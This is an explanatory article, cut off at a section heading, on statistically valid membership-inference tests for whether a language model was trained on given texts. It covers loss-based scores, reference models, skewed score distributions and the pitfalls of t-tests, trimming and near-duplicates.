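# Statistically valid tests of whether a model was trained on particular data

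## What a training-data test is and what makes it valid

A training-data test is a statistical procedure for finding out whether a developer trained a language model on a particular text when the tester can't see the training data. Researchers call a text from the training data a *member* and any other text a *non-member*. A *membership test* uses the model's behaviour to decide which of the two a text is. Most papers call this a "membership inference attack", a name that comes from privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to attacks that identified individuals in medical datasets.

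Demand for such tests now comes from three sources. The first is benchmark makers, who publish sets of exam questions and compare models by their scores. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect earlier exposure rather than ability. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, write that this contamination is becoming more likely and harder to detect because developers increasingly mix benchmarks into the later stages of training.

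A rights holder that sues a developer, such as a newspaper or photo agency, has the different problem of persuading a judge that its work went into the model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, cite Getty Images' suit against Stability AI and the New York Times' suit against OpenAI as examples.

The remaining use is checking a developer's safety claims. A developer may say that it filtered hazardous material out of the training data, or that it made a finished model "unlearn" harmful text that it noticed too late. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) mentions the second case. For an outside evaluator checking such claims, the more serious mistake is a false all-clear, whereas for benchmark makers and rights holders it is a false accusation.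 A test that rarely detects anything will usually give an all-clear whatever the developer did.

### How training shows up in the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, gives the probability of the whole text *x*:

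$$p(x) = p(t_1)\cdot p(t_2 \mid t_1)\cdot p(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2)\cdots p(t_n \mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

For anything longer than a sentence this number is absurdly small, so people take logarithms and average. The result, with its sign reversed, is the *loss* of the text:

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{\log p(x)}{n} = -\frac{\log p(t_1) + \log p(t_2 \mid t_1) + \cdots + \log p(t_n \mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})}{n}$$

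With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A low loss means that the model predicted the text well. Here is a five-token sentence with invented probabilities, before and after a developer trains a model on it:

| Token | Probability before | Negative log | Probability after | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| ferry | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.003 | 5.81 |
| leaves | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
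| at | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| noon | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| **Loss (average)** | | **3.27** | | **2.92** |

The loss falls because of how training works. At each step, the training algorithm computes the loss on a batch of texts and moves the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. This update affects the loss on texts outside the batch only indirectly, to the extent that they resemble the texts in it.

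Real effects are far smaller than the one in the table. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect by re-running a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI with public data and a public recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert into the training stream. The institute's own run, which used the same data without the insertions, served as the control. For documents new to the model, one exposure raised the log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token on average, which makes each token about 2% more probable. Later training weakened the effect, and documents inserted early kept at most about 21% of their peak gain.

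Differences between texts are much larger than an effect of that size. Nearly any model has a low loss on a proverb and a high loss on a page of serial numbers. Topic matters too. In the same experiment, arXiv papers that never entered the training stream gained 0.0421 nats per token because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. That is nearly twice the inserted papers' extra gain over their partners, which was 0.0232. A low loss is therefore evidence only relative to a baseline, so membership tests compare the *suspect set*, the texts in question, with a *comparison set* of texts that the auditor believes to be non-members.

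### The null hypothesis and the two kinds of error

The *null hypothesis* is that the developer did not train the model on the suspect text. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is vague, since it could cover any model trained on any data at all. They make it precise with a thought experiment in which the developer collects a dataset containing the text *x*, then flips a coin and deletes *x* before training if the coin lands tails. The null hypothesis is that the coin landed tails. Everything else is the same whether it lands heads or tails.

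The auditor chooses a test statistic *T*, for instance the loss on *x*, and a rejection region *S*, the values of *T* that will count as proof. Two probabilities then describe the test for a model *f*:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \Pr[T(f,x) \in S \mid f \text{ trained without } x]$$

$$\text{power} = \Pr[T(f,x) \in S \mid f \text{ trained with } x]$$

Power is also called the true positive rate. An auditor who makes accusations at random 1% of the time has a false positive rate of 1% and a power of 1%, so a test is useful only to the extent that its power exceeds its false positive rate.

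The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the p-values are correct, an auditor who accuses whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly accuse at most 1% of innocent developers. Most problems with membership tests arise because the p-values are not correct. A test is *calibrated* if its actual false positive rate is no higher than its stated one.

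To compute correct p-values, the auditor needs to know how *T* varies when the null hypothesis is true. The direct way is to train many models without *x* and measure *T* on each. This is feasible with small models, and Carlini and colleagues trained up to 256 per dataset. Outsiders do not know the training data of a large commercial model, and could not afford to retrain it if they did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership tests on arbitrary data cannot give convincing proof, because nobody can bound their false positive rate.

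*Exchangeability* avoids this problem. Items are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, like cards in a shuffled deck. Suppose that under the null hypothesis the suspect text and 99 comparison texts are exchangeable. Then each of the 100 texts is equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the probability that the suspect text does is 1/100. This holds for any model and any loss distribution, and it requires no retraining.

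A valid test needs a reason to believe that the suspect texts and the comparison texts are exchangeable. Choosing at random which texts to publish provides that reason. Comparing articles from 2016 with articles from 2023 does not, because the names and events differ, and a model trained on neither set may still predict one of them better. The effect of this *distribution shift* looks the same as the effect of training on one of the sets. Zarzecki and colleagues tested three published methods for auditing whole datasets in 335 trials, and only 201 verdicts were correct. One method, which relies on a comparison set, wrongly identified data as training data when the two sets differed in distribution.

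### Why a good AUC can hide a weak test

Papers usually grade a score by its *AUC*, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it is a poor guide to whether a score can support an accusation. An accuser relies only on the most extreme scores, while the AUC averages over every threshold, including those that would wrongly flag most non-members. Carlini and colleagues note that false positive rates above 50% account for more than half of the AUC.

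Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) provide figures that show this in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a small dataset) and counted the members that each score identified. The table shows results for one of their eleven text collections, a set of synthetic texts labelled Stanford. A *reference model* is a second model whose loss shows how predictable a text is, regardless of whether the tested model was trained on it.

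| Score | AUC | Power at 10% false positives | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss alone | 0.590 | 17.0% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Loss minus reference model's loss | 0.742 | 36.0% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Loss divided by reference model's loss | 0.781 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| Comparison over short windows of tokens | 0.854 | 58.3% | 19.4% | 3.4% |

Despite its AUC of 0.854, the test misses more than 96% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Dividing has a higher AUC than subtracting but catches fewer members at that rate. These results are for fine-tuning, which is the easy case because the model usually sees a small dataset several times. In an older result from Carlini and colleagues, loss alone told an image classifier's members from non-members with 60% accuracy, but caught no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It was good at recognising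 non-members by their high loss, which raised both its AUC and its accuracy.

Banaei and colleagues tested for documents that OLMo 2 had seen once during training. Their reference model was a twin trained on the same data without those documents, which no outside auditor could have. The test reached an AUC of 0.767, but with one threshold for all sources it detected only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Adjusting the score token by token and setting a threshold for each source raised this to 31.4%. At the lower detection rate, if 100 of 1,000 documents are members, the test flags about 4 members and 9 non-members. Most of its accusations are then false although each has a p-value of 0.01 or less, so a p-value is not the probability that an accusation is wrong.

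Pooling weak scores helps a great deal. With 13 matched pairs and the same reference, a test of whether the whole collection was used in training had 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. Tests that pool scores to reach a single conclusion about a set are called *dataset inference*.

### What "trained on" can mean

The null hypothesis concerns "the text *x*", and whether it is true can depend on what counts as *x*. The training set may contain an exact copy of a news article, a near-duplicate (such as the same agency report in another paper with the last paragraph cut), only a paraphrase, or only a blog post that quotes two sentences.

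Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how badly a test can fail when its designer doesn't distinguish training on a record from training on its near-duplicates. They fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on news articles, and varied separately whether the training data contained an article and whether it contained near-duplicates of that article. They set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on runs that contained neither. When only the near-duplicates were present, the test wrongly declared the article a member 99.70% of the time. For articles without near-duplicates, the false positive rate stayed close to the stated rate, so the threshold itself was sound. Paraphrases that shared little wording with the article raised the false positive rate much less, to 10% at a stated 5%.

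The overall error rate then depends on how common near-duplicates are. If a share π of the absent texts have near-duplicates in the training data, the rate is

$$(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{none}} + \pi\,P_{\text{near-duplicate}}$$

where each *P* is the rate of false verdicts in that group. With π at 10%, a nominal 1% becomes about 11%. The same scores answered a looser question well: they detected with an AUC of 0.98 whether the model had seen some version of the article. Liu and colleagues advise auditors to declare which question they are asking, and to give no verdict on the exact text when they cannot rule out near-duplicates.

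Even with the training data in hand, someone must decide what counts as a match. The usual rules are based on shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters in its contamination checks for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. If one shared run is enough, a novel counts as a member of the training data even when the data contain only a review that quotes a sentence from it. Strict rules have the opposite problem, because they can exclude text that a model can still recite. The same researchers took passages that a model could recite, deleted every exact copy of them from the training set, and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model still completed about 40% of the passages word for word, helped by near-duplicates, shorter fragments and patterns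 that were easy to guess.

Non-members can also overlap heavily with the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that held-out GitHub files shared on average 76.9% of their 7-grams with it. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) accept a text as a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams occur in the training corpus, whereas an earlier benchmark allowed 80%. But a strict filter leaves unusual texts, which are easier to tell from members for reasons unrelated to training. In the 2024 paper, filtering the GitHub files this way raised an AUC from 0.690 to 0.908. Shi and colleagues therefore chose members whose wording resembled that of their filtered non-members. The best method they tried then reached an average AUC of 0.68 across all kinds of text and model sizes.

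The right meaning depends on the purpose of the test. Tests for benchmark contamination or hazardous content should count paraphrases, because a paraphrased exam question with its answer can spoil a benchmark and a hazardous protocol remains hazardous when reworded. A rights holder who claims that the developer copied one particular file needs the narrowest meaning, which is the hardest to prove given the near-duplicate results.

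### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives the usual terms for access to a model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access gives a limited view of the inner workings, white-box access covers the weights and everything derived from them, and "outside-the-box" access covers records of how the developer built the system.

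An auditor who sees only the model's answers can ask it to continue a passage or answer benchmark questions, and can also approximate its loss. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) repeatedly ask the model for the next word and estimate the probability of the true word from how often it, or a word close in meaning, comes up. On GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, the method identified 42% of members on average at a 5% false positive rate. It took ten samples for every word, plus ten more under each of two added prefixes. The evaluation had 120 non-members, far too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

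Token probabilities give the exact loss, and most published tests assume access to them. The auditor needs probabilities for a text they supply, but the interface described in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) returned them for tokens the model wrote. Even this kind of access has become less common. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. A user on Google's forum reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that recent Gemini versions do not return them either.

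Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute its loss on any number of texts, inspect its internal activations and train it further. But the weights contain no list of training texts, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically doesn't include the training data. An auditor who has the weights therefore still needs a null distribution.

With training records, a tester can search for the data instead of inferring whether it was used. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo data for shared passages of 40 words or more, and had to discard 156 documents they had meant to use as unseen. The search may have missed shorter or reworded overlaps, and no search can find data that is missing from the records. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), higher levels of assurance will probably require token-level outputs, weights and non-public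 records. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that companies resist deeper access because it can expose trade secrets and personal information.

### The parts of a test

At any level of access to the model, the auditor starts by computing a score from the model's behaviour on one text. The auditor then compares it with data showing what scores look like without training on the text. A reference distribution converts the gap between the two into a p-value. This distribution can come from shuffling or ranking texts, or from random marks that the owner placed in the data before release. Very small p-values require estimating the distribution's far tail, where there are few or no observations. An auditor who tests many documents or models must also correct for the number of tests, because a thousand calibrated tests at the 1% level will produce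 about ten false positives if no training on the data occurred.

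## The scores auditors compute and why their distributions are skewed

The common scores all start from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a text. They differ in how they correct for some texts being easier to predict than others, regardless of the training data. No correction is complete, and the corrected scores often include a few extreme values. These values cause problems when an auditor averages the scores and runs a t-test, the standard test for comparing means.

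### Scores from the tested model alone

The simplest score is the average loss ℓ(*x*), compared with one threshold for all texts. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) explains that an auditor who uses a single threshold confuses easy non-members with members. This is why loss alone identified no members at a strict threshold in Carlini and colleagues' image experiment.

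With text, repetition is a common reason for a misleadingly low loss. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes a search for memorised passages in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Ranking the output by likelihood worked poorly, because GPT-2 also gave high probabilities to strings such as "I love you" repeated many times. One of the corrections used zlib, a common compression program that shortens files by replacing repeated strings. If *z*(*x*) is the size of the compressed text in bits, the score is

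$$s_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{\ell(x)}{z(x)}$$

The zlib score divides a text's loss by its size in bits after zlib compression, and a low value suggests that the text was in the training data. A repetitive text has a low loss but also compresses to very few bits, so its score is not unusually low. A familiar proverb also has a low loss, but it contains no long repeated strings for zlib to compress, so the division does not correct for its familiarity.

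Published versions of this score differ and can rank the same texts differently. The 2020 paper divides the perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, by the compressed size. *Privacy Evaluation Benchmarks for NLP Models* (2024) uses the logarithm of the perplexity, which is the loss. Longer texts also get lower scores, because ℓ(*x*) is an average per token while *z*(*x*) grows with the text. This was not a problem in the GPT-2 search, where every sample was 256 tokens long. With texts of unequal length, the auditor should divide the total negative log-probability by *z*(*x*) instead.

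Easy tokens cause a different problem. Nearly any model predicts the second half of a common phrase, and averaging in such tokens dilutes whatever the rarer words reveal. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their score, Min-K%, averages only the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If *M* is that set of tokens,

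$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A high score suggests that the text was in the training data. The value of *k* was set to 20 after values from 10 to 50 were tried on held-out data. In the earlier example of the ferry that leaves at noon, setting *k* to 40 means the score uses the two least likely of the five tokens, "ferry" and "noon". Training raises this score from −5.06 to −4.31, a change of 0.75, while the average loss over all five tokens changes by 0.35.

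A token can have a low probability because the model expected something else, or because many continuations were plausible. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, separate these cases by standardising each token's log-probability:

$$\frac{\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The score is again the average over the lowest *k*%. Suppose there are ten possible tokens and the actual one has a probability of 0.2. If the other nine share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual token is the most likely one and its standardised value is +2.0. If one other token has a probability of 0.7 and the remaining eight share 0.1 equally, the value is −0.5. Min-K% uses the same value, log 0.2, in both cases.

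An auditor can also use altered copies of the text as the baseline. The GPT-2 search compared a passage's perplexity with its perplexity in lower case. For the "neighbour" score, a baseline in *Gap-K%* (2026), the auditor swaps some of the words and compares the original loss with the average loss of the altered versions. Both methods rely on the assumption that the alterations make a text harder to predict by about the same amount whether or not it was in the training data.

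### Scores that need other models

A reference model gives a more direct measure of difficulty than any of these corrections. If its loss on the text is ℓ_R(*x*), the score is

$$s_{\text{ref}}(x) = \ell(x) - \ell_R(x)$$

A low value suggests membership. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) tested this score on images and found that using ten reference models instead of one raised the AUC by at most 0.05.

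The ideal reference model is otherwise identical to the tested model but trained without the suspect text, and every substitute introduces some error. Shi, Ajith and colleagues used smaller models trained on the same data, such as LLaMA-7B as the reference for LLaMA-65B. If the smaller model was also trained on the suspect text, subtracting its loss removes part of the membership effect along with the effect of the text's difficulty. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used references that had not been trained on general web text, such as Phi-1.5, which was trained on synthetic text. These references are less likely to have been trained on the suspect text, but the texts that are hard for them differ from those that are hard for the tested model, and that difference stays in the score.

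The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, goes further and estimates a separate pair of distributions for each example. The auditor trains many models on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them have seen the example *x* and half have not. For each model, the auditor takes the probability *p* given to the correct label and computes

$$q = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

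The transformation is necessary because neither *p* nor its logarithm is close to normally distributed across models, whereas *q* roughly is. The auditor then fits one normal curve to the values from the models that saw *x* and another to the values from those that did not. The score for the tested model is the ratio of the two curves' heights at its own value of *q*:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(q;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(q;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

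Subtracting a reference loss corrects for the average difficulty of an example. LiRA also corrects for how much the result varies from one training run to the next. A gap of 0.1 is strong evidence if the value normally varies by 0.02, but weak evidence if it varies by 0.5. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test based on *q* has higher power than LiRA's likelihood ratio test at the same false positive rate, if both distributions are correct.

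On a standard set of small images, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while subtracting the average loss of models not trained on the image identified 1.3%. The gain was much smaller for text. With a small GPT-2 trained for 20 passes over its data, the figures were 1.4% and 1.1%.

A version that needs less compute leaves out the models trained on *x*. It computes the probability that a normal variable with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out exceeds the observed *q*, which is a p-value for that one example. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version lost at most a fifth of the power. But very small p-values computed this way depend on the far tail of the normal curve, where the 128 models that Carlini and colleagues trained for most datasets provide no observations.

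### Where the extreme values come from

Chen and colleagues examined what is left in the scores after subtracting a reference loss. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B for three passes over 10,000 texts from the Khan Academy part of Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks and articles. The reference was the same model before fine-tuning, and the non-members were 10,000 held-out texts from the same source. For more than 10 million tokens they computed the reduction in loss,

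$$\Delta_j = \ell_j^{R} - \ell_j^{T}$$

where *R* is the reference model and *T* the fine-tuned one. The sign is the reverse of the earlier formula, so a positive value means that fine-tuning improved the prediction.

Skewness and excess kurtosis describe the shape of the resulting distributions. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is positive when the long tail is on the right. Excess kurtosis uses fourth powers instead of cubes and subtracts 3, so that a normal distribution scores zero. A high value indicates heavy tails.

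| Token loss reduction | Members | Non-members | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (nats) | 0.393 | 0.331 | |
| Skewness | 2.82 | 2.63 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | above 18 | above 18 | 0 |
| Beyond three standard deviations | 1.77% | not reported | 0.3% |

The average reduction on texts the model had never seen was 84% of the reduction on members. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the style and vocabulary of the collection, and only the remaining 0.062 nats per token distinguishes members from non-members.

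The largest reductions in loss are the least informative about membership. A token's loss usually falls sharply only if the token occurs many times in the fine-tuning data, as a technical term or a phrase that opens every lesson might in a set of textbooks. These tokens are just as frequent in held-out texts from the same source, so the right tails of the distributions for members and held-out texts nearly coincide. A word that could identify one particular member has to be rare elsewhere, and fine-tuning lowers its loss only slightly.

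The clearest difference was in the left tail, among tokens that the model predicted worse after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that raising the probability of domain words lowers the probability of other tokens, but less so for tokens in the training texts. They also found no sign that the model had memorised whole passages, since the extreme values were scattered through the texts, with spacing within about 5% of what random placement would give.

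These extremes strongly distort an average. At a rate of 1.77%, a text of 512 tokens contains about nine of them. Chen and colleagues put outliers at 10 to 100 times the size of typical fluctuations, so nine tokens can outweigh the other 503. Two non-members may then get very different scores only because one uses more of the domain's stock phrases.

### Counting signs over short windows

Their remedy is to ignore the size of the reductions and count how often there is one. They slide a window of *w* consecutive tokens along the text, add up the reductions inside it, and record a vote for membership if the sum is positive. For a text of *n* tokens, the share of positive votes is

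$$V_w(x) = \frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\Delta_j > 0\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The final score averages this share over ten window lengths between 2 and 40 tokens. A domain word with an enormous reduction can now swing only the few windows that contain it, and each of those counts for no more than any other.

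A single token is so noisy that its sign carries little information, but a long window is likely to contain an extreme domain word that determines the sign of the whole window. If 2% of tokens are extreme, 8% of four-token windows contain at least one, compared with 48% of 32-token windows. On the Khan Academy texts, the AUC was 0.834 with four-token windows and 0.702 with 32-token windows. Taking signs also mattered more than using windows. Across datasets, the mean AUC was 0.835 when averaging the signs of the window sums and 0.728 when averaging the sums themselves.

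Over all eleven text collections, the method reached an average AUC of 0.839, against 0.754 for the best earlier method, and raised power at a 1% false positive rate from 5.2% to 14.6%. The results for Amazon reviews show how much the averaging step can cost:

| Score | AUC | Power at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.523 | 1.0% |
| zlib | 0.523 | 0.9% |
| Min-K% | 0.521 | 1.2% |
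| Min-K%++ | 0.523 | 1.1% |
| Loss minus reference model's loss | 0.804 | 1.5% |
| Sign votes over windows | 0.901 | 16.3% |

Without a reference model, all the scores do about as well as guessing. Subtracting that model's loss raises the AUC to 0.804, but at a strict threshold the test still catches hardly more members than guessing would. Sign votes do not always perform best. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, they caught 2.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while a classifier that combined several loss statistics caught 3.5%.

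These results depend on fine-tuning, where membership is easier to detect, and on using the exact model that was fine-tuned as the reference. With GPT-J-6B, a model from another family, as the reference, the AUC for Khan Academy fell from 0.833 to 0.673, slightly below the 0.685 from a simple ratio of average losses. Texts used only in pretraining are much harder to identify. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% and Min-K%++ had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.55 on ordinary web pages. A developer can also make detection harder by paraphrasing some of the training data. When Chen and colleagues did this to about 15% of the fine-tuning data, chosen for its low loss, the AUC of the sign votes dropped to 0.494.

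The share of positive votes needs a comparison set, like any other score, because it is not a p-value. Non-members also had an average loss reduction of 0.331 nats per token, so there is no reason to expect their windows to split evenly between positive and negative, as Chen and colleagues assume in an appendix. Overlapping windows also share tokens, so a text with 500 windows provides far fewer than 500 independent votes. An auditor who treated the votes as independent, fair coin flips could accuse almost any developer whose model had learned the domain.

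### What skew does to a t-test

Suppose an auditor has scores for *n* texts and knows the mean *b* that such scores would have without training. (From here on, *n* counts texts, not tokens.) The one-sample t-test divides the distance from *b* by its estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - b}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where *x̄* is the average of the scores and *s* their standard deviation. The auditor then treats *t* as approximately normal, which is justified for large *n*. How large *n* must be depends on the skewness and on how small a p-value the auditor wants.

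If the scores have a long right tail, a sample without the rare high values has a low average. It also has a small standard deviation, which makes *t* even more negative. A sample with high values has a high average but also a large standard deviation, which limits how large *t* gets. As a result, *t* falls far below zero more often than it would under a normal distribution, and far above zero less often.

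The first term of the Edgeworth expansion, a standard correction to the normal approximation, gives the approximate size of the error. For a one-sided test with nominal rate α, cut-off *z* and scores of skewness γ, the actual rate in the bad direction is

$$\alpha + \frac{\gamma\,(2z^2+1)\,\varphi(z)}{6\sqrt{n}}$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With 100 texts whose scores have a skewness of 2.7, the formula gives:

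| Nominal false positive rate | Cut-off *z* | Approximate actual rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 8.0% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.40% | 4 |
| 0.01% | 3.719 | 0.06% | 6 |

The relative error is therefore largest for the small p-values that an accuser would most like to present. Halving the error takes four times as many texts, and getting the actual rate of the 0.1% test down to 0.11% would take about 93,000. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out later terms of the expansion, which matter at this sample size. When the skew makes false positives rarer, the formula subtracts the same amount and gives a negative probability for a 1% test.

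The effect of a right skew depends on whether high or low scores indicate membership. Loss reduction is right-skewed and high values indicate membership, so the error favours the developer and the test loses power. With raw loss, low values indicate membership, so if it is also right-skewed because a few texts are very hard to predict, the test produces too many false accusations.

The problem is smaller in practice because the skewness of 2.7 is for single tokens, while a text's score usually averages hundreds of them. If the tokens were independent, averaging 512 of them would divide the skewness by √512, to 0.12, and the nominal 0.1% test would have an actual rate of 0.11% even with 100 texts. But tokens in the same text are related, and some texts are full of domain words while others have none. Min-K% also averages only a fifth of the tokens, all from one tail. The auditor should therefore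 measure skewness on the scores of whole texts.

Most audits also compare two groups. If the suspect and comparison sets are the same size and their scores have the same distribution, swapping the groups reverses the sign of *t* without changing how likely the data are. The distribution of *t* is then exactly symmetric, so the skewness error cancels, leaving a smaller error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The cancellation fails when the groups differ in size. With 100 suspect texts and many thousands of comparison texts, the comparison set's average score is almost a fixed number, so the error is close to that of the one-sample test.

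For their dataset test, Maini and colleagues used a linear regression to combine 52 scores into one number per text. They then ran a t-test on equal groups of suspect and held-out texts, with up to 1,000 in each. Skewness should have little effect in that design. But their p-values were often 10⁻³⁰ or lower, and 2,000 texts are too few to confirm that *t* follows the normal curve that far into the tail.

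### Why a test of a mean needs a limit on the tails

No useful test of a mean works for scores of every shape, as Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. If a test of whether a mean equals *b* keeps its false positive rate at or below α for every distribution with a finite mean, then its power is also at most α for every alternative, so it is no better than accusing at random.

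The proof uses rare, enormous values. Suppose the true mean of an auditor's scores is 0.02 and the null hypothesis is that it is 0. A second distribution is identical except that one text in a million scores about −20,000, which brings its mean to 0 and makes the null hypothesis true. A sample of 100 texts has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one of those texts, so the two distributions almost always produce the same data. A test that rarely rejects the null hypothesis under the second distribution must therefore rarely reject it under the first, where it is false. Making the extreme value rarer and larger shrinks the difference between the two rejection rates toward zero, and the same construction works for any sample size.

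The t-test appears to escape this result only because its users assume that the tails are mild enough for the normal approximation. A more secure way out is a score with known limits. For independent scores between *a* and *c*, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average of *n* scores exceeds its expected value by *d* or more:

$$\Pr[\bar{x} - \mathrm{E}[\bar{x}] \ge d] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2nd^2}{(c-a)^2}\right)$$

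The share of positive votes always lies between 0 and 1, so the bound applies whatever the distribution of the token losses. But using it reduces the test's power. With 100 texts and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the average share must exceed its known baseline by 0.186. Limiting each text's average gain to between −1 and +1 nat also makes the bound usable, but it would take about 28,000 texts to bring the threshold down to 0.0221 nats, the effect of a single exposure that Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2.

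Auditors can also test a null hypothesis that does not involve the mean. Rank tests assess whether the suspect and comparison texts are exchangeable, and Bahadur and Savage's result does not apply to that hypothesis.

### What clipping and trimming change

Auditors often deal with extreme scores by clipping them (replacing every value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off) or trimming them (deleting every value beyond it). Clipping changes the hypothesis to one about the mean of the clipped scores, and trimming changes it to one about the mean of the middle of the distribution. Both equal the ordinary mean when the distribution is symmetric, but not when it is skewed.

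Trimming skewed scores shifts their mean, which can produce a false accusation. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 has a skewness of 2, and trimming 2.5% at each end lowers its mean to 0.93. If low scores point to membership, and an auditor trims the suspect scores but compares them with an untrimmed baseline of 1, the suspect mean will be 0.07 lower even if the model never trained on those texts. Collecting more texts makes this gap more statistically significant.

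With two groups, the auditor can avoid this error by applying the same cut-offs to both. If the texts are exchangeable, their clipped scores are too, as long as the auditor fixes the cut-offs in advance or computes them from the pooled data without regard to group. However, the cut-offs affect what kind of training the test can detect. If the model memorised three articles out of 1,000 word for word and learned almost nothing from the rest, the only evidence is three extreme scores, which trimming removes. In the data of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the largest token reductions came from domain words, so limiting their influence helped. The auditor has to decide which case is more plausible before seeing the scores, because trying several cut-offs and reporting the best one raises the false positive rate.

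Maini and colleagues removed the top and bottom 2.5% of the combined scores before their t-test. When preparing the individual scores for the regression, they had also tried clipping outliers or replacing them with the mean, but found these methods distorted the scores and led to false positives on some datasets.

Trimming can invalidate the p-value if the auditor deletes the extremes of each group separately and then uses the ordinary t-test formula. The remaining scores vary less than the original ones, so the formula underestimates the standard error of the trimmed mean, by about 11% if the scores are normally distributed and 2.5% are removed at each end. In large samples, the false positive rate is then about 7% for a nominal 5% test and about 0.3% for a nominal 0.1% test. To correct the standard error, the auditor can divide the standard deviation of the clipped scores, instead of the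 trimmed ones, by 0.95√*n*, where *n* is the number of texts before trimming.

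## Why loss-based tests often fail on large pretrained models

For large pretrained models, the scores usually contain almost no information about membership, because the models process most of their training texts only once, among millions or billions of others. Handling extreme scores correctly therefore helps little. Several published tests still reported high success rates on such models. Later work traced much of that success to the evaluation sets, where members and non-members came from different years, so anyone could tell them apart without using the model.

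### Near-chance results on Pythia

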